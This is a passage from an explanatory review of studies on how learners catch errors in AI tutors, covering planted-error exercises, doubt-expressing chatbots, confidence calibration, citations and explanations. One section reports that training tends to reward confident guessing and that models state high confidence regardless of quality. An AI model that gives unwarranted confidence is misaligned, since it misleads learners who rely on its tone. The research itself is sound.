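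A total of 907 students used AlgoGPT in four lab sessions. The researchers report how often students passed the problems, but not how often they rejected faulty code. They also couldn't always tell a planted mistake from the model's own misunderstanding. Pass rates were 39 to 78% in the mode that planted errors and 77 to 92% in a plain chat mode, but the problems differed in difficulty. In a survey of 155 students, most answers about planning and reflection were mildly positive. Yet 62% of all students solved fewer than 30% of their problems, and Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that repeated failure could reinforce misconceptions. Students who accept a planted mistake and are never told about it have also been deliberately taught something false.

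Looking for errors can even raise trust. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to find problematic or unfair chatbot responses (*How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*). In 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected, and on average they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many treated the session as a personal audit that the chatbot had passed.

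Some increase is reasonable, since someone who expected a terrible chatbot and found a mediocre one should think better of it. But a short audit says little. Suppose a good tutor gets 1% of answers wrong and a poor one 5%, and a learner asks ten questions and notices no errors. If she notices errors with probability d, her odds that the tutor is the good one should be multiplied by

(1 − 0.01d)¹⁰ / (1 − 0.05d)¹⁰.

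For an expert who notices every error (d = 1), this is about 1.5. For a learner who notices 15% of them, roughly the reporting rate with the statistics chatbot, it is 1.06. If she checks and finds no errors, that is very weak evidence, though it will feel to her like a success.

The best evidence that practice carries over comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail. The pupils predicted whether a given question would get a good reply, tried it, judged the reply and improved the question. Two days later they used a chatbot to solve six science problems unlike anything in the workshop. The researchers suggested a question to ask for each problem, but left important information out of half of these questions without telling the pupils.

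Workshop pupils who used one of the vague questions followed it up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for pupils who had not attended. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's reply was correct. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other pupils.

The 116 pupils were not randomly assigned, because the workshop had to fit class timetables, and 27 who attended it missed the later session. Those who returned may have been keener. The replies were poor because the questions were vague, and an incomplete answer is easier to recognise than a fluent false one. Clerc and colleagues did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources, and they say the study shows no lasting gain in learning.

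| Exercise | Detection | Trust | Learning | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting faulty code (Sakibayev and colleagues) | Yes, in exams with known errors | No | Exam marks, without a fair comparison | Not tested |
| Reviewing AlgoGPT's code (Balakrishnan and colleagues) | Not reported | No | No | Not tested |
| Probing a chatbot (Tolsdorf and colleagues) | Problems found, but not those missed | Yes | No | Not tested |
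| Workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | Yes, for inadequate replies | Questionnaire only | No, pupils had the chatbot's help | Yes, two days later |

### Teaching the basics first

Practice in doubting is of limited help to learners who don't know the subject. Tiffany Li, who led the statistics experiment, therefore proposes that students learn the basics before they use a chatbot. The classroom robot study supports this, since pupils who had solved a problem themselves were much better at judging the robot's answer to it. Delaying chatbot use could also keep students from taking shortcuts that weaken their learning. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* reports that students who used ChatGPT without restrictions while learning remembered less later.

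Nobody appears to have tested whether it helps pupils to learn the basics before they use a chatbot. The Kazakh students had all passed an entrance exam in programming, so they knew the basics, but the study had no comparison group who didn't. The Turkish maths experiment is somewhat discouraging, because GPT Base lowered exam scores even though a teacher had reviewed each topic first. But one short review is a weak version of teaching the basics first, and no group used the chatbot before the review.

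A proper experiment on whether waiting helps would randomly assign students to two groups, with the same lessons and the same number of hours with a chatbot. One group would have the chatbot from the first week, and the other only after passing a test on the basics. Both groups would then start a new topic with a tutor that has occasional errors planted in its answers, and take an exam without it a month later. The new topic is essential because a student who has mastered averages is a beginner again when the course reaches confidence intervals. If the benefit of waiting doesn't carry over to new topics, the school would have to take the chatbot away at the start of every chapter.

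## A chatbot that expresses doubt or gives shorter answers

Besides warning learners to be more careful, developers can change how the chatbot answers. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li and colleagues, who had earlier planted errors in a statistics chatbot, tested two such changes with people learning a science or maths subject. They made one chatbot less wordy and had another express doubt in every answer.

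Learners with the less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors that contained logical fallacies, but they didn't consult other resources more often. Learners whose chatbot always expressed doubt adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. The study was quasi-experimental, like the earlier one, so differences between the learners may explain part of these results.

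### Errors that show in the text

A logical fallacy is a step that doesn't follow from what came before. Suppose a chatbot explains a confidence interval of 170 to 174 cm for the average height of a group of students: "The average height probably lies in this range. The average describes the students. So nearly all the students are between 170 and 174 cm tall." A learner can find the fallacy without a textbook, because an average can lie in a narrow range while many individuals fall outside it. If a page of definitions and encouragement separates the three sentences, she has to remember the first until she reaches the last.

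Other errors are not apparent from the text itself. For example, a chatbot may define the standard deviation as the average squared distance from the mean, which is actually the variance. This definition is as coherent as the correct one, so a beginner would have to check another source to discover the mistake. Shorter answers did not make learners check other sources, so they probably do little to help with such errors.

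What the developer cuts also matters. If the chatbot just states that nearly all the students are between 170 and 174 cm tall, its answer is even shorter, but it still gives the false conclusion and no longer shows the faulty reasoning behind it.

### Doubt about everything

Suppose a tutor begins an answer with "I'm not sure, but". By Bayes' rule, this should multiply the learner's odds that the answer is wrong by

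P(doubt | the answer is wrong) / P(doubt | the answer is right).

If the tutor begins every answer this way, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. Like a general warning, the phrase doesn't help her choose which answers to check.

Constant doubt still reduced the number of wrong answers people adopted, probably because it lowered their trust in everything the chatbot produced. Lower trust also has a drawback when the chatbot is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, those who trusted it more were less accurate when it was wrong but more accurate when it was right.

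A learner who rejects a wrong answer still lacks the right one. If she discards a false account of confidence intervals and moves on to the next problem, she avoids a misconception but doesn't learn what a confidence interval is. This may be why the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues recommend making the chatbot's expressions of doubt more credible and keeping learners engaged with the subject when they stop using the chatbot.

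### Calibrated confidence

A more credible tutor would express doubt only where it had grounds for it. Its confidence is calibrated if the figures it states match how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right, and of those it gives with 60% confidence, about 60% are. In symbols,

P(right | stated confidence = c) = c

for every value of c that the tutor uses.

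Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose two astronomy tutors give the same ten answers. The five descriptions are all right, but two of the five calculations are wrong.

| Answers | Right | Confidence stated by tutor A | Confidence stated by tutor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five descriptions | 5 of 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Five calculations | 3 of 5 | 80% | 60% |

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

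Σ (share of all answers in the group) × |share right in the group − stated confidence|.

Both tutors have a calibration error of zero. Tutor A is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer. Because that figure never changes, it doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong any more than constant doubt would.

Suppose a learner has time to look up five of the ten answers. With tutor A, she can only choose at random and will find one of the two errors on average. With tutor B, she looks up the five calculations and finds both errors. She doesn't need to know any astronomy to choose them. Tutor B gave its lower figure for both wrong answers but only three of the eight right ones, so seeing that figure multiplies the odds of an error by 1 ÷ (3/8), or about 2.7, and raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 40%.

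### Can models supply the signal?

LLM training has tended to reward confident answers. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, describe an OpenAI paper which argues that models hallucinate largely because "I don't know" earns the same training score as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer cost four points, a model with a probability p of being right would expect to score

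p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

from guessing, which beats the zero for "I don't know" only when p is above 80%.

People's preferences add to the problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that users prefer answers that sound certain, and that developers train models on such preferences. It also describes earlier work in which models answering in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. Someone who relied on those models' tone would have done worse than someone who ignored it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research from 2023 in which models, now very old, reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

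More recent results are better. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models chose their hedges poorly by default, but improved when researchers prompted them explicitly or trained them further. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), models gave useful confidence figures without special training, and asking for a figure worked about as well as more resource-intensive methods.

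Two prompts that meant the same thing could produce different confidence figures for the same answer. If a tutor flags answers below 70% confidence, and one wording yields 74% where another yields 66%, the developer's choice of words decides whether the learner sees a flag. Asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree is not a reliable check either, because a model can repeat the same error, as GPT-5.1 did on two of the physics questions. The analysis recommends using confidence to decide which answers to check, not as proof that they are correct.

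Most of this research concerns facts. *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* (2026) calls research on models' confidence in educational uses "particularly limited" and finds that researchers have paid little attention to models' confidence about stereotypes. Confidence scores are also poorly suited to flagging stereotypes, because when a bias shows only across many answers, no single claim deserves a low score.

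### Do people use it?

Expressions of doubt affect how people respond to an AI, but they don't always help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, without improving accuracy. People who simply accept fewer answers reject some correct ones along with the wrong ones.

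Doubt expressed mostly about wrong answers would be more useful, but it would also make the other answers seem safer. Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers, four of them wrong, and hedges on three of the wrong ones and five of the right ones. Only one of the 92 answers without a hedge is wrong, so a learner is justified in trusting them more than the tutor's answers in general, but that trust makes her even less likely to catch the remaining error.

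Confidence labels have little influence when people have no reason to believe them. *When Should I Trust This?* reports an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each read one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Most also saw a label indicating high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about as much difference.

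This modest response was sensible, because the labels carried no information and nobody could have told from one answer whether they did. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the model's stated confidence. Novices can't judge a tutor's accuracy well, so a school would have to test whether the tutor's confidence figures are reliable and tell pupils the result.

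The figures also need an explanation. In interviews with eight people for *When Should I Trust This?*, some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One participant assumed a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Most preferred percentages to words because they seemed more exact, but in the large experiment people trusted the chatbot less when it gave percentages than when it used simple labels.

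One test of showing people a model's own confidence figures had discouraging results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model had been least sure of.

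| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often overall, even though the shading was meant to signal doubt. Part of the problem may be that the shading is based on the probability the model gave to each word, which is an unreliable measure of whether a statement is true. A word can get a low probability because "large" and "big" would both fit, even when the fact is not in doubt, and a false sentence can consist of highly predictable words.

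Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test what current methods produce, so they did not select answers with good uncertainty scores. As a result, the participants had a weak signal from a small model released in 2024. A better signal might have helped them more, though laypeople have little knowledge of their own to rely on when medical questions are hard.

That difficulty would remain even if the signal were perfect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed the AI more when its confidence scores were high and less when they were low, but their decisions got no better. The cases with low scores were also hard for the people. A beginner who sees a 40% confidence score on her tutor's explanation can't replace it with one of her own. She also needs a textbook, a teacher or a worked example.

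### Citations

A citation gives the learner a source to look up, and checking it is easier than judging the answer. She may not know whether a statement about variance is true, but she can usually see whether the cited page is about variance.

A citation may raise a learner's trust even if she never opens the source. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park summarise 2025 research by Ding and colleagues, in which citations raised people's trust even when the sources were irrelevant. Trust dropped sharply among people who checked a citation and found that it did not fit. Sohn, Hong and Park also cite an estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations fail to support the answer. A learner who doesn't open the sources can't tell which citations these are.

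People might be more likely to open a chatbot's sources when it expresses doubt. Sohn and colleagues had six adults answer obscure quiz questions with a chatbot that began some of its answers with "I'm not sure". Each answer came with a source that either supported it or was unrelated. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with the phrase and 30% of those without it. After opening the source, they accepted the answer 58% of the time when the source supported it and 16% of the time when the source was unrelated.

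The study had only six participants, so these figures only justify running a larger one. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced right and wrong answers across relevant and irrelevant citations, so an irrelevant source was no sign of a wrong answer. Participants who rejected an answer because of its source were being careful, but they would have rejected right answers as readily as wrong ones. With a real tutor, an irrelevant source is probably some evidence of an error, though a true statement can still come with a useless link.

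*When Should I Trust This?* cites work by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked sources became better at telling when they could rely on the AI, although they still relied on it too much. It adds that people often ignore links to other sites and engage more with evidence that opens inside the answer. The people interviewed for the study wanted to see the exact passage behind a claim. Showing a learner that passage would remove most of the effort of checking. She would still have to trust that the tutor had not left out a qualification in the next sentence, and understand the passage well enough to notice if it conflicted with the claim.

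### Explanations

In 2023, Si and colleagues reported that an LLM's explanations helped people verify claims, except when the explanations were convincingly wrong. Later work suggests that explanations also make people rely more on the model in general. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites a 2025 study with that result, and the tutors and non-tutors who judged praise with GPT-4's advice also relied on it more when it gave written reasons.

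The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues shows one way this can happen. Its diagram of reasoning steps gave arguments for the model's answer and sometimes against it. People who saw the diagram followed fewer links and searched the web less than people who saw no uncertainty information, perhaps because weighing the arguments on the screen felt like checking. One of them explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information". Yet they were less confident in their final answers, at 3.96 on a five-point scale compared with 4.25. They accepted wrong answers about as often as the group without a diagram, so searching less did no visible harm here.

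Readers can miss an error even when an explanation contains everything they need to catch it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, the chatbot showed its working in the wrong physics answer. It multiplied force by mass to get an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared for a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. The correct calculation divides force by mass, which gives 2. By the wrong formula, the same push would make a heavier block speed up faster, so a loaded lorry would be easier to get moving than an empty one. Most adults know that is false without any physics. Yet the working did not detectably help, because the difference between people's accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers was not significantly larger for physics than for plant care or drug doses, where the chatbot gave only instructions. A tutor could help more by asking the learner what its formula predicts for a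 heavier block.
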